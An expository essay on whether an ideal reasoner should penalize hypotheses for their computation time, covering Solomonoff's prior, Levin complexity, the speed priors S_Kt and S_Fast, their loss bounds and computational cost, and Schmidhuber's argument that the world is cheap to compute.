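# Whether an Ideal Reasoner Should Penalize Hypotheses for Their Computation Time

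## Hypotheses as programs, and the question of their running time

Inductive inference is reasoning from what one has observed to what one has not, such as predicting tomorrow's sunrise from a thousand past ones. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a fully general method that treats every hypothesis as a computer program that generates the data and gives shorter programs more initial trust. The method ignores how long a program runs. Some later writers think running time should count, so that a hypothesis needing a trillion steps to produce the data would start with less trust than an equally short one needing a thousand. The dispute is partly mathematical and partly about what a degree of belief is for.

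### Credences, priors and updating

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A reasoner's prior is the set of credences it assigns to hypotheses before seeing the data. When data arrive, a Bayesian multiplies the prior credence in each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to those data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose someone has credence 0.8 that a coin is fair and 0.2 that it has two heads, and then sees three heads in a row. The probability of that result is 1/8 for a fair coin and 1 for a two-headed coin, so the products are 0.1 and 0.2, which rescale to credences of 1/3 and 2/3. The handbook chapter *Conditionalization* explains the idea behind the rule, which is that learning should reflect past suppositions, so after seeing three heads one should believe what one already believed on the supposition of three heads.

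The rule does not determine the 0.8 and the 0.2. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes a "Bayesian establishment view" on which nothing could. On this view, rationality requires coherent credences and proper updating, but the prior carries one's inductive assumptions, which have no absolute justification. Solomonoff's approach is an attempt to do better. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace it to two old maxims that seem to conflict. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Ockham advised discarding all but the simplest. A prior over programs can respect both by keeping all the programs and giving the simple ones more weight.

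Rathmanner and Hutter argue that any inductive problem can be stated as predicting how a string of 0s and 1s continues. The string encodes the observations, and a hypothesis is a program that outputs it. The shorter the program in bits, the simpler the hypothesis. This differs from everyday simplicity. In the essay *Occam's Razor*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares Maxwell's equations with the god Thor as explanations of thunder and lightning. Thor is easier to explain to a human, because humans have a built-in vocabulary for anger but not for calculus. But a program that simulates Maxwell's equations is far easier to write than one that simulates an angry mind.

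### The Solomonoff prior

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, which is fixed by the choice of reference machine. This machine is a universal computer, meaning it can imitate any other computer given suitable instructions, and both program length and running time are measured relative to it. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, use a machine that reads its program and writes its output in one direction only, so it cannot change what it has already written.

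Now feed this machine a stream of fair coin flips in place of a program that somebody wrote. The Solomonoff prior, M, gives a string x the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p that output x

Here |p| is the length of p in bits, and 2^-|p| is the chance that |p| coin flips spell out p. For example, on an invented reference machine, just three programs produce the sixteen-digit string 0101010101010101.

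| Program | Length | Weight | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 for ever | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0 |
| Print 01 eight times, then 1 for ever | 14 bits | 1/16,384 | 1 |
| Copy out whatever digits come next in the program (here, the sixteen digits) | 20 bits | 1/1,048,576 | 0 or 1, equally likely |

All three programs fit the data perfectly. Their weights are in the ratio 4,096 to 64 to 1, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is about 0.984. In this scheme, the copying program represents the hypothesis of a fair coin. Each further digit makes it one bit longer, so its weight halves with every observation, while the weight of "repeat 01" stays the same as long as the pattern holds.

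The real M sums over infinitely many programs. It is attractive because its predictions converge on the true probabilities whenever the data come from a computable probability distribution. Schmidhuber (2003) adds in *The New AI* that the expected deviation, summed over the infinite future, stays below a fixed constant.

M is not computable, however, because no general procedure can distinguish programs that will never print x from programs that are merely slow to print it. One can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^-|p| each time a program p prints x. The estimate never falls and it converges to M(x), but one never knows how close it is. Predictions are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such values, and the ratio can rise or fall as both estimates rise. Sterkenburg proves that M's predictions cannot be approximated even from below.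 Because some programs print x and then nothing more, M(x followed by 0) and M(x followed by 1) can add up to less than M(x). An assignment of probabilities with such gaps is called a semimeasure.

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Sterkenburg shows this with a simplified form of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by calculating the predictor's forecast at each step and writing down a digit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. This procedure is itself a program, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. So if a time penalty or any other change makes M's predictions computable, M will fail to learn some computable sequences. It remains open whether those sequences matter.

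### Running time and Levin complexity

M also ignores how long its programs run. Two programs of equal length count equally even if one prints x in fifty steps and the other needs more steps than there are atoms in the galaxy. Write t(p,x) for the running time, the number of steps that program p takes on the reference machine to output x. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) distinguishes two ways of bringing it into a measure of simplicity. One is a deadline: look for the shortest program that produces the string within a given number of steps. The other, which Leonid Levin introduced, is a price. The Levin complexity of a string is

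Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log t(p,x) over all programs p that output x

with the logarithm to base 2. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) gives the practical motive, which is that a very short program is of little use if it runs for a million years before answering.

Each doubling of the running time thus adds as much to the total as one extra bit of program length. Compare a program of 100 bits that runs for 2^40 steps, about a trillion, with a program of 120 bits that runs for 2^10, about a thousand. The slow program is 20 bits shorter, so M, which considers only length, gives it about a million times the weight. Adding log time to length gives totals of 140 for the slow program and 130 for the quick one. One kind of speed prior weights programs by 2^-|p| divided by t(p,x), and so favours the quick program by a factor of about a thousand. The rate of one bit per doubling is a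 convention. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* places ordinary program length and Levin's measure on a continuum, along which log time can count for more or less.

*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) applies both kinds of weighting to the same small programs, written in a language of five instructions and a halt symbol. Each of the 125 three-instruction programs is encoded in 11 bits. The length-only weighting gives them all the same weight, while the time-penalised weighting also depends on the step at which each one halts.

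Unlike M, Kt is computable. A program can always produce x by containing it verbatim, so Kt(x) is at most roughly the length of x plus the logarithm of that length, as *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) notes. A program whose length plus the logarithm of its running time exceeds this bound cannot attain the minimum, which leaves a finite list of programs to try, each for a finite number of steps.

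The logarithm keeps the penalty small in many cases. Schmidhuber's earlier paper *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* mentions the second billion binary digits of π, which look random although a very short program produces them. If that program takes a trillion steps, its running time adds about 40 bits, whereas listing the digits takes a billion bits. The penalty is severe only when the running time grows extremely fast. If a program's running time doubles with each observed digit, the penalty is one bit per digit, the same number the copying program needs even though it explains nothing about the data.

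A program's length and running time both depend on the choice of reference machine. Moving a program to another machine requires an interpreter, which adds the same number of bits to every program. The interpreter also slows the program down, and Filan and colleagues assume that this slowdown is at most polynomial among conventional (non-quantum) computers. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) puts the slowdown on an efficient universal machine at a factor of about log t, while Schmidhuber warns that single-tape machines can square the running time. For a program of 2^40 steps, a slowdown by a factor of 40 adds about 5 bits to the Levin cost, and squaring the running time adds 40. Changing the machine therefore alters M by at most a constant factor, but it can alter a time-penalised weight by a factor that grows with the running time.

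Sterkenburg gives a reason to be wary of even the constant: for any one string, a suitable choice of machines can make the difference in complexity as large as one likes. Claims that one hypothesis is shorter or faster than another are safe only when the gap is wide or everyone has agreed on the machine beforehand.

### Generation, evaluation and search

To call a hypothesis expensive to compute can mean three different things, and much of the debate runs them together.

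The generation time of a hypothesis, t(p,x), is the number of steps it takes to produce the world's history, and it doesn't depend on who is considering the hypothesis. The evaluation effort is the work a reasoner does to find out what the hypothesis predicts. Either can be large while the other is small. A program that counts to a trillion before printing each 0 has an enormous generation time, but anyone who reads its code can see at once that it will print 0s. A program that tosses a hundred hidden coins and prints a digit that depends on all of them in a complicated way finishes almost instantly, but to find the probability of a 1, a reasoner may have to work through as many as 2^100 combinations.

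Search effort is the work needed to find a hypothesis. Checking a proposed key to a coded message takes a moment, but finding a 100-bit key by trial and error can take 2^100 attempts. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber conjectures that the apparent noise in nature comes from a short and fast program, but concedes that the program may be hard to find and that no upper bound on the search time is known in advance.

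Levin's measure, Kt, reflects both the time a program takes to generate a string x and the time it takes to find that program, which may explain some of the confusion. Filan and colleagues describe a search procedure that works in phases. In phase i it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i-|p|) steps, so shorter programs get more time. A program that outputs x does so in phase i exactly when its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so the search finds the program that minimizes this sum after about 2^Kt(x) steps. Kt is thus close to the logarithm of the time a blind search needs. This is a good reason to examine hypotheses in order of increasing Kt, but whether one should also believe them in that order is a separate question.

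### Two ideals of reasoning

The answer also depends on which ideal reasoner one has in mind. An unbounded reasoner has no limit on the computation it can use to evaluate and search hypotheses, so the only computation time that could bear on its credences is the time needed to generate the world. That could matter only if slow worlds are less likely to be the real one. Solomonoff's theory fits this ideal. Solomonoff called algorithmic probability a "gold standard" for induction, and Sterkenburg likens this to the project in epistemology of stating norms that actual reasoners do not satisfy but can approximate.

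The best possible bounded reasoner has limited time, memory or reliability, and does as well as anything with those limits could. Schmidhuber asks how such a reasoner can best allocate limited computation time to candidate solutions. Searching for hypotheses and evaluating them both use up its resources, and it gets no predictions from a hypothesis it cannot evaluate within its limits.

Sterkenburg doubts that a bounded reasoner should be thought of as an approximation of the unbounded one, made by taking M, cutting every program off after a fixed number of steps, and raising the limit as hardware improves. Any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to M for some choice of reference machine and cut-off, so the advice to approximate M rules out no computable method. Every computable approximation also loses M's guarantee of learning all computable sequences, which was the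 reason for admiring M. A time penalty could therefore be a mistake for the unbounded reasoner and still be part of the best policy for a bounded one.

Three arguments for a time penalty recur in the literature. The first is that M cannot be computed, while a prior that discounts slow programs can be computable. The second, from Schmidhuber, is that if a machine with limited resources generates the world, outputs that take very long to compute should be correspondingly rare. The third, which the LessWrong post *k types vs t types what priors do you have* develops, is that every step in deriving a prediction is another chance to go wrong, so theories that need long derivations deserve less trust. The main objection, which a commenter raises under the same post, is that nature seems to do hard computations without effort (a thrown ball follows its path whether or not anyone calculates it),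 so the difficulty of computing a hypothesis is no evidence against its truth.

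## What the mathematics of speed priors proves

The first of the three arguments for a time penalty, the tractability argument, is that the penalty can make a prior computable. This argument is easier to check than the other two because Schmidhuber, and later Filan, Leike and Hutter, defined speed priors precisely enough to prove how well they predict and how long they take to compute.

### Two ways of charging for time

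Both priors are based on the phased search of the previous section, which Schmidhuber calls FAST in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. In phase i, FAST runs each program p of at most i bits for 2^(i-|p|) steps, where |p| is the program's length in bits. In phase 10, a one-bit program gets 512 steps and a ten-bit program gets one. There are 2^k programs of k bits and each gets 2^(i-k) steps, so each length gets 2^i steps in total and the whole phase takes i × 2^i steps. FAST eventually prints the beginning of every computable string. It does so about as quickly as the string's fastest program would alone, apart from a constant factor that grows exponentially with the length of that program's shortest description.

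Schmidhuber turned FAST into a prior by halving the weight of each successive phase:

S_Fast(x) = the sum over all phases i of 2^-i × (the sum of 2^-|p| over the programs p that print x in phase i)

A program that prints x in one phase prints it again in every later phase, but the later contributions together only double the first, so its weight depends mainly on the phase i in which it first succeeds. That phase is |p| + log t(p,x), rounded up, so 2^-i is about 2^-|p|/t, and the program's weight in the prior is about 2^-2|p|/t. Length counts twice because a longer program gets fewer steps per phase and so succeeds later, and the formula also multiplies its weight by 2^-|p|.

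Filan and colleagues proposed a variant that counts length once:

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| / t(p,x) over all programs p that print x

The difference is large enough to change which of two programs gets more weight. In the previous section's comparison, the slow program, A, is 100 bits long and takes 2^40 steps, while the quick one, B, is 120 bits long and takes 2^10 steps. Each prior gives a program a weight of 2^(−p), where p is that prior's penalty for the program.

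| Prior | Cost in bits | Cost of A | Cost of B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | length | 100 | 120 | A, by 2^20 |
| S_Kt | length + log time | 140 | 130 | B, by 2^10 |
| S_Fast | 2 × length + log time | 240 | 250 | A, by 2^10 |

FAST finishes B in phase 130 and A only in phase 140, yet S_Fast gives A about a thousand times the weight of B. One extra bit of length lowers a program's weight as much as one doubling of the running time under S_Kt, and as much as two doublings under S_Fast. Anyone who wants a time penalty therefore has to choose how much running time should count the same as one bit of length, and these two natural definitions rank an ordinary pair of programs in opposite orders.

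S_Fast, like M, can also be described with coin flips. Schmidhuber's algorithm GUESS flips a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes i flips, it sets a budget of 2^i steps. It then runs the reference machine, flipping the coin again whenever the machine needs another bit of program and halving the remaining budget each time. S_Fast(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Sampling this way is easy in practice, although the expected running time is infinite because a budget of 2^i steps has probability 2^-i, so each of the infinitely many possible budgets adds one step to the average.

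### How little weight slow strings receive

Filan and colleagues prove that the strings no program can print within t steps have a total S_Kt weight of at most 1/t. Many of these strings begin with others of the same kind, and adding the weights of both would count some programs twice. In their short proof, they therefore keep only those whose shorter beginnings can all be printed within t steps, so that no remaining string begins with another.

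Any program p that prints a listed string takes more than t steps, so its weight is less than 2^-|p|/t. The machine cannot erase its output, so if one of these programs began with another, its output would begin with the other's output, which cannot happen for strings on the list. Any sequence of coin flips can therefore begin with at most one of these programs, so their probabilities of 2^-|p| add up to at most 1 (the Kraft inequality). Dividing by t gives the bound. For t = 2^40, the strings that take more than about a trillion steps have a combined weight of less than a trillionth.

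This is a fact about the prior and is not evidence of how often slow strings occur. Schmidhuber worked in the opposite direction, first postulating a 1/t rule for reasons about how the universe is computed, then choosing S_Fast to satisfy it.

Printing n digits takes at least n steps, so the bound limits the total weight of all n-digit strings to at most about 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Taken literally, a speed prior therefore gives no weight to infinite sequences, and Schmidhuber accepts this for S_Fast. Someone who only wants to predict the next digit can ignore this consequence by comparing the weight of x followed by 0 with the weight of x followed by 1.

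Under both priors, slow programs also lose weight relative to quick ones as data accumulate. Suppose some program p prints the first n digits in f(n) steps. Then the combined S_Kt weight of all the programs that need at least g(n) steps is at most 2^|p| × f(n)/g(n) times the weight of the quick ones. This bound goes to zero if g grows faster than f, but it may take a long time. If p is 100 bits long and needs n steps, and the slow programs need n^2, the bound is 2^100/n, so it doesn't guarantee that the quick programs outweigh the slow ones until the data run to more than 10^30 digits.

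*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) examines what speed priors imply for the search for ever shorter descriptions of an object. Under the speed prior, the best compression found so far is probably the final one, because a shorter program that takes much longer to run has little prior weight. Of the three priors the paper compares, the speed prior gives the least reason to expect further progress.

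### How well the speed priors predict

A prior that is easy to compute is still useless if it predicts badly. Filan and colleagues test S_Kt on data from a probability distribution μ for which some algorithm can calculate μ(x), at least to within a constant factor, in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits. After each digit, the predictor guesses the next one and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. The benchmark is an informed predictor that knows μ from the start.

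Let L be the informed predictor's expected total loss over n digits, and let D be the expected value of ln(μ(x)/S_Kt(x)), a measure of how far the prior underrates what happens. The excess loss of the S_Kt predictor is at most

2D + 2√(L × D)

This inequality holds for any prior, so it remains to show that D is small. Filan and colleagues show this by constructing a decoder. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each possible string of digits, each as wide as the string's probability. The decoder reads its program as a binary fraction and prints the digits of the interval that contains the fraction. A string of probability 1/1,024 has an interval wide enough to contain a program of at most 12 bits, two more than the ideal 10. The decoder runs in polynomial time, so S_Kt(x) is at least μ(x) divided by some polynomial in n. The logarithm of a polynomial grows in proportion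 to log n, so D grows no faster than log n.

Since L is at most n, the excess loss is at most of the order of √(n log n). For a million digits, that is a few thousand multiplied by a constant that depends on μ. The excess loss per digit goes to zero as n grows.

The result is better when the data contain no randomness, because the informed predictor then makes no errors. The S_Kt predictor makes at most 2D errors, or about 1.39 × (|p| + log t) for any program p that prints the data in t steps. This limits it to about 180 errors by the time program B has run for 2^10 steps, if B is the source, and to about 194 by the time program A has run for 2^40 steps, if A is the source. Each doubling of the running time adds 1.39 to the bound, so for a sequence computable in polynomial time the number of errors grows at most logarithmically in n.

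The theorem shows that a penalty of one bit per doubling of computation time does little harm when the source is quick to compute, but it gives no reason to think that the penalty improves predictions. The proof only requires the penalty to be polynomial in t, so dividing by t squared, or by the square root of t, would give a bound of the same form. M, which has no time penalty, does at least as well. Sterkenburg argues similarly that M is provably reliable because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in its class, and that it is unclear what the preference for short programs adds.

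### The open question about S_Fast

S_Fast also makes only logarithmically many errors on deterministic sequences that a program can compute in polynomial time. A single program of fixed length prints the whole sequence, so counting its length twice just doubles a constant.

The proof gives no useful bound for random data. A program that prints n fair coin flips has to contain them, so it is about n bits long. The true probability of the string is 2^-n, but a program of that length has an S_Fast weight of about 2^-2n. D then grows in proportion to n, and the bound on excess loss rises above n, the largest possible loss. The same happens with any source that supplies randomness at a steady rate. Filan and colleagues can show only that S_Fast(x) is at least the square of μ(x), divided by a polynomial.

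No proof can avoid this squaring, because a sum of squares is never larger than the square of the sum, and so S_Fast(x) is at most a constant times the square of M(x). It is less clear how much the squaring matters. A predictor only compares the probabilities of the two possible next digits, and for a fair coin these are equal and stay equal when squared. But if a coin lands heads nine times in ten and the squaring operates digit by digit, the odds on heads go from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1. Someone who only has to name the likelier side would still correctly say heads. If missing a tail is twenty times as bad as missing a head, however, they should bet on tails at the true odds but would bet on heads at the squared ones. This argument is only heuristic, but it fits the suspicion of Filan and colleagues that the S_Kt result fails for S_Fast on random sequences. They left the question open in 2016,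 and it still appears to be open.

### The cost of computing them

M is incomputable because a program that has not yet printed x might do so at any later time, and would then count with its full weight. A time penalty limits how much such programs can add. Suppose one runs every program of up to T bits for T steps. The machine needs a step to read each bit of its program, so every computation left out takes more than T steps. By the reasoning behind the 1/t bound, these computations add at most 1/T to S_Kt(x) in total. One can stop once the weight found so far is large compared with 1/T, because the remaining error is then relatively small.

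The prior would be computable even with a much weaker time penalty. If each program's weight were divided by log t instead of t, slower programs could still add only an amount that shrinks to zero at a known rate, so one could stop computing once that amount was small enough. M's incomputability therefore supports some time penalty, however slight, but not the specific penalty of one bit per doubling of computation time.

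These priors are computable but far from practical. S_Kt(x) can be as small as about 2^-|x|, so T has to reach about 2^|x|, and there are 2^T programs of T bits to run. Filan and colleagues therefore get a running time that is doubly exponential in the length of the data. S_Fast takes less time to compute because it penalizes program length twice, so programs much longer than 2|x| bits contribute almost nothing and the calculation can omit them. Its running time is exponential, about 2^(2|x|). For twenty digits, ignoring smaller factors, S_Fast takes about a trillion steps, while the number of steps for S_Kt has more than 300,000 digits.

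Better algorithms may exist. Filan and colleagues do not know how much improvement is possible, but they prove that no algorithm can closely approximate either prior in polynomial time on all strings.

Speed priors take less time to compute when the data come from a fast program, because some program then has a large weight, the search finds it early, and the remaining weight is negligible by comparison. On a sequence computable in polynomial time, S_Fast takes time polynomial in n, while S_Kt takes exponential time. But the running time of the S_Fast algorithm also includes a factor of 2^(2|p|), where p is the program that generates the data. If p has 100 bits, this factor is 2^200, or about 10^60. It comes from searching for p, and more data does not reduce it.

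### Why a good predictor lies outside the class it predicts

The speed priors fail to reach polynomial time because of the same property that makes them good predictors. If someone had a polynomial-time method of approximating S_Kt to within a small fraction, they could use it to build a sequence as in Putnam's argument, writing at each step the digit that the method rates as less likely. If the two digits tied, they would write 1 and let the predictor guess 0.

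Each digit takes a polynomial number of steps, so the whole sequence is computable in polynomial time. The loss bound, which also holds for close approximations, implies that a predictor using the method makes only logarithmically many errors on this sequence. But the sequence is constructed so that the predictor errs on every digit. This contradiction means the method does not exist. Filan and colleagues use nearly the same argument for S_Fast.

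The only change from Putnam's version is that "computable in polynomial time" replaces "computable". The argument shows that if a class of methods is closed under running a predictor and doing the opposite, no predictor in the class can learn everything in it. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) gives a quantitative version for computable predictors. For each one, there is a computable sequence on which it is expected to get at least a third of the digits wrong, however long the sequence runs, although another computable predictor makes no errors on it.

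Leshem then chooses the primitive-recursive forecasters as the largest convenient class that a computable predictor can handle. These are programs in which the number of passes through each loop is fixed before the loop starts. They always finish, so one can list them and combine their forecasts. Leshem's predictor gives forecaster number e a starting weight of 1/((e+1)(e+2)), adds the forecasters one at a time, and shifts weight towards those that do well. Its average loss ends up no worse than that of any forecaster on the list. The predictor is computable but, by the diagonal argument, not primitive recursive.

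Leshem's construction does not penalize running time. A primitive-recursive program can take extremely long to finish, but its weight depends only on its place in the list. So there are at least two ways to get a computable universal predictor. One is to penalize running time, and another is to leave out every program that is not guaranteed to finish.

Vladimir Vovk had taken that other route in 1989, with tighter limits. He fixed in advance how many steps a hypothesis may take to calculate the probability of n digits, and how many bits of its program it may read in doing so. If the time limit is polynomial and the reading limit is logarithmic, a single polynomial-time predictor can learn every source that stays within both. The reading limit makes this feasible because c log n bits allow only about n^c different programs, few enough to try them all.

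Filan and colleagues prefer S_Kt because it doesn't require choosing a time limit. Someone who allows n^3 steps has no guarantee for a source that needs n^4, whereas S_Kt covers both. This generality is an advantage, but it counts against the tractability argument. Vovk's predictor runs in polynomial time and S_Kt provably does not, so a reasoner whose only objection to M is that it is hard to compute does better with a fixed time limit than with a penalty on computation time.

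People who try to use a speed prior tend to end up limiting computation time anyway. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) adopts the speed prior as a more practical substitute for M. Because running every program for every length of time is still impractical, the paper then replaces the speed prior with a version that has a fixed program length and a limit on steps. It acknowledges that this version is not guaranteed to converge to the full speed prior.

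### Quick programs that are hard to find

A more basic obstacle to making prediction fast by penalizing slow programs is that many fast programs are hard to find. The evidence comes from cryptography. A one-way function's output is quick to compute from its input, but no efficient method can find an input that produces a given output. Most modern encryption assumes that such functions exist, though nobody has proved it.

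If they do exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell apart from coin flips. *The program is still there* (2026) uses this to construct targets of N bits, each of which has a fast program of only about √N bits. No polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program of N/2 bits. For a target of a million bits, the short program would have about a thousand, and an efficient search would fail to find one of half a million. (The theorem concerns the limit of large N, so these figures only illustrate the proportions.)

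S_Kt gives a high weight to the program that printed such a string, because the program is short and fast. If the program has 1,200 bits, counting the seed and the instructions, and runs for 2^40 steps, the error bound allows S_Kt fewer than 1,800 mistakes in a million digits. A predictor that runs in polynomial time does barely better than guessing, so it gets about half a million wrong. The time penalty does not help here because it applies to the generator's steps, which are few, and not to the search for the seed, which is what makes the problem hard.

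One-way functions may not exist. The same paper notes that if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, then a polynomial-time algorithm finds the shortest fast program. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* surveys what is known about this connection and reports that nobody yet knows whether one-way functions exist or whether P = NP. It adds that the hardness results concern very general learning tasks, such as learning from every source that an efficient program can sample, and that narrower tasks may well be easier.

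Some recent work looks for tasks of that narrower kind. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) observes that few efficient algorithms are guaranteed to become nearly perfect at predicting a rich natural class of deterministic sequences, and offers one for highly repetitive sequences. It restricts the structure of the data and does not refer directly to how long a program takes to generate it.

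*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) keeps a general class of sources but studies an easier task. Items arrive from an unknown process, which may be any process that a program can sample within a fixed polynomial time limit. The learner has to label each item correctly, for instance as healthy or diseased, but does not have to predict the items. The labels must follow a fixed rule from a known class, and that class must have a small VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of items that its rules can label in every possible way. The paper gives one algorithm whose error rate goes to zero for every such process. The algorithm runs in polynomial time when the VC dimension is fixed, but it needs a subroutine that finds a rule to fit any given set of labelled examples.

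Their algorithm relies on a universal time-limited distribution, a relative of the speed priors. Samples from this distribution, like the output of GUESS, are easy to draw. But if one-way functions exist, it is hard to draw a continuation of a given beginning, which predicting the data would require. The algorithm avoids this difficulty by never conditioning the distribution on what has happened so far, and this is the most encouraging recent result for anybody hoping to exploit the speed of natural processes.

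### Approximating M without a time penalty

A defender of M can answer that nobody needs a new prior, because one can keep M as the ideal and use computable approximations in practice. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that this answer undermines another answer the defender relies on.

Two standard complaints about M are that it depends on the reference machine and that it is not computable. Defenders reply to the first that versions of M for different machines differ by at most a constant factor, so their predictions almost surely converge as data accumulate. They reply to the second by offering computable approximations. But the first reply holds only for M itself, and may fail for the approximations. By Putnam's argument, any computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and different priors may do this to different sequences. The convergence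 theorem does not apply to two priors that disagree about what has probability zero.

Neth shows how this can happen with a simple pair of computable priors. One treats the data as fair coin flips, and the other assigns probability 1 to every digit being 0. After a thousand zeros, the fair-coin prior still gives another zero a probability of one half. The priors also disagree as much as possible about whether the zeros will go on for ever, since the first gives this probability 0 and the second gives it probability 1. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart published a theorem in 2018 showing that if two priors disagree about which events have probability zero, at least one of them must assign positive probability to shared evidence driving them towards maximal disagreement. So two approximations to M might differ for ever, and the choice of machine or approximation method would then always matter.

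One could admit only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. Neth replies that they would then all exclude some of the same computable sequences from the start, which is a substantive assumption about the world, and M was supposed to require no such assumption beyond computability.

A better reply for the defender is that the approximations are only tools. On this view, M gives my credences and I use an algorithm to estimate them, much as someone might use 3.14 to estimate π without believing that π is 3.14. If two algorithms disagree, at least one is a poor estimate, which is no objection to M. Neth grants that this reply would escape the dilemma if a reasoner could have M as its prior, but doubts that any physical reasoner can, because physical reasoners seem able to represent and act on only computable priors.

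Sterkenburg's argument further challenges the comparison with π. Anyone making a prediction must at some point stop improving the estimate and use it. If a computable rule decides when to stop, then the rule and the estimates together form a computable predictor, and there is a computable sequence that this predictor never learns. If no computable rule decides, then the method cannot be carried out. It is possible to know how far off an estimate of π is, but in general nobody can know this for an estimate of M.

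A predictor that is close to the Solomonoff mixture M on average can still predict badly in a particular environment. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers predictors whose expected loss exceeds M's by at most a small amount η when the data come from M itself. In an environment whose shortest description has K bits, such a predictor's cumulative error can be of the order of η × 2^K. This is because the environment has only about 2^-K of the mixture's weight, so a predictor can neglect it and still look accurate on average. If η is 0.001 and K is 30, the error can reach the order of a million. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) finds that the problem remains even if the approximation must be computable. Removing it would require a stronger restriction, such as a uniform limit on resources.

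Speed priors do better than M on one of these points, because approximations to S_Kt come with a known margin of error. Any two approximations on the same machine therefore agree as closely as one likes, given enough time, and the margin gives a principled point at which to stop. Speed priors do no better on the choice of machine. Changing the machine can alter a program's S_Kt weight by a factor that grows with its running time, so the proof that the choice eventually stops mattering for M does not carry over. If the source is computable in polynomial time, two S_Kt predictors with different machines both approach the best possible loss, because the loss bound holds for each. But this agreement depends on the world being quick to compute, which is the sort of substantive assumption that Neth said agreement would require. Schmidhuber also assumes that a computation generates the data themselves.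 He calls this assumption stronger and more radical than Solomonoff's, which requires only that the probabilities be computable and so allows data that arise by chance.

One can use the weights of a speed prior without believing that slower programs are less likely to describe the world. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, defend Solomonoff's prior M as the optimum in the limit of infinite computation. They treat the competing programs as rival methods of prediction, and the goal is to do nearly as well as every accessible method. Losing to a method that nobody could have used doesn't matter. They count a method as inaccessible if stating it would take information that one doesn't have. But a method that needs longer than the age of the universe to produce a forecast is also inaccessible, and someone who accepts their reasoning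 could give it less weight for that reason.

The mathematics fits this reading well. Sterkenburg sets out the standard result that a weighted mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most -log w, where w is that predictor's starting weight. Under S_Kt, a program that predicts the data perfectly has weight 2^(-|p|)/t, so the mixture's total loss is at most |p| + log t bits, which is the program's Levin cost. The penalty then sets how much extra loss one will accept relative to each predictor, and one can choose it without believing that slow worlds are improbable. It does not reduce the computation needed to run the mixture.

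## The argument that reality is cheap to compute

Schmidhuber bases his argument for a time penalty on the resources of whatever computes the world, not on the reasoner's convenience. If those resources are limited, even an unbounded reasoner should give less credence to worlds that take very long to compute.

He started out with the opposite view. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, imagined a Great Programmer who wrote a program that runs every computable universe on a Big Computer. This programmer "does not worry about computation time", and the paper accordingly uses a version of Solomonoff's prior with no time penalty. By 2000, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, the programmer had a budget. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, then presented the resulting prior as a new measure of simplicity. The argument runs as follows:

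1. The whole history of the world is the output of a computation, including whatever looks random.
2. A short program can run all other programs together, and the most efficient way of doing so slows each one by only a constant factor.
3. Whatever runs this program has limited resources, so the later phases of the run are less likely to happen.
4. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so it should be half as likely.

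Everything that takes this method more than n steps to compute therefore has a combined prior weight of about 1/n. This is the postulate behind S_Fast.

### Running every universe

Schmidhuber objects to using the coin flips in the usual definition of M to explain the world, because a random string has no description shorter than itself, so the flips would remain unexplained. He proposes instead to run every possible program and add up the weights of those whose output matches the world. This requires less information than running one chosen universe. The program that runs them all is very short, but a typical universe has no short program, because fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

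It also takes surprisingly little time. A program that listed all strings in order of size would need more than 2^n steps to reach a string of n ones. Suppose instead that one program gets every second step, the next gets every second one of the remaining steps, and so on. The program that prints ones for ever then gets a fixed share of the steps, so it prints n ones in a number of steps proportional to n.

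The fixed shares can be tiny. A 100-bit program is roughly 2^100th in the list, so it gets about one step in every 2^(2^100). FAST, the phased search behind S_Fast, also slows each program by a constant factor, but it gives this program roughly one step in every 2^100.

### What Schmidhuber has against M

Later phases of FAST approximate M more and more closely, but no computable rule determines which phase is late enough. Using M is therefore like picking a phase at random while giving zero probability to every phase whose number one could compute. Schmidhuber thinks all the probability should instead go to phases that some machine could reach.

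He describes M's demands as approaching "uncountable resources", which overstates the problem. Every program that contributes to M(x) prints x after a finite number of steps, and therefore in some finite phase, although the number of steps has no computable limit.

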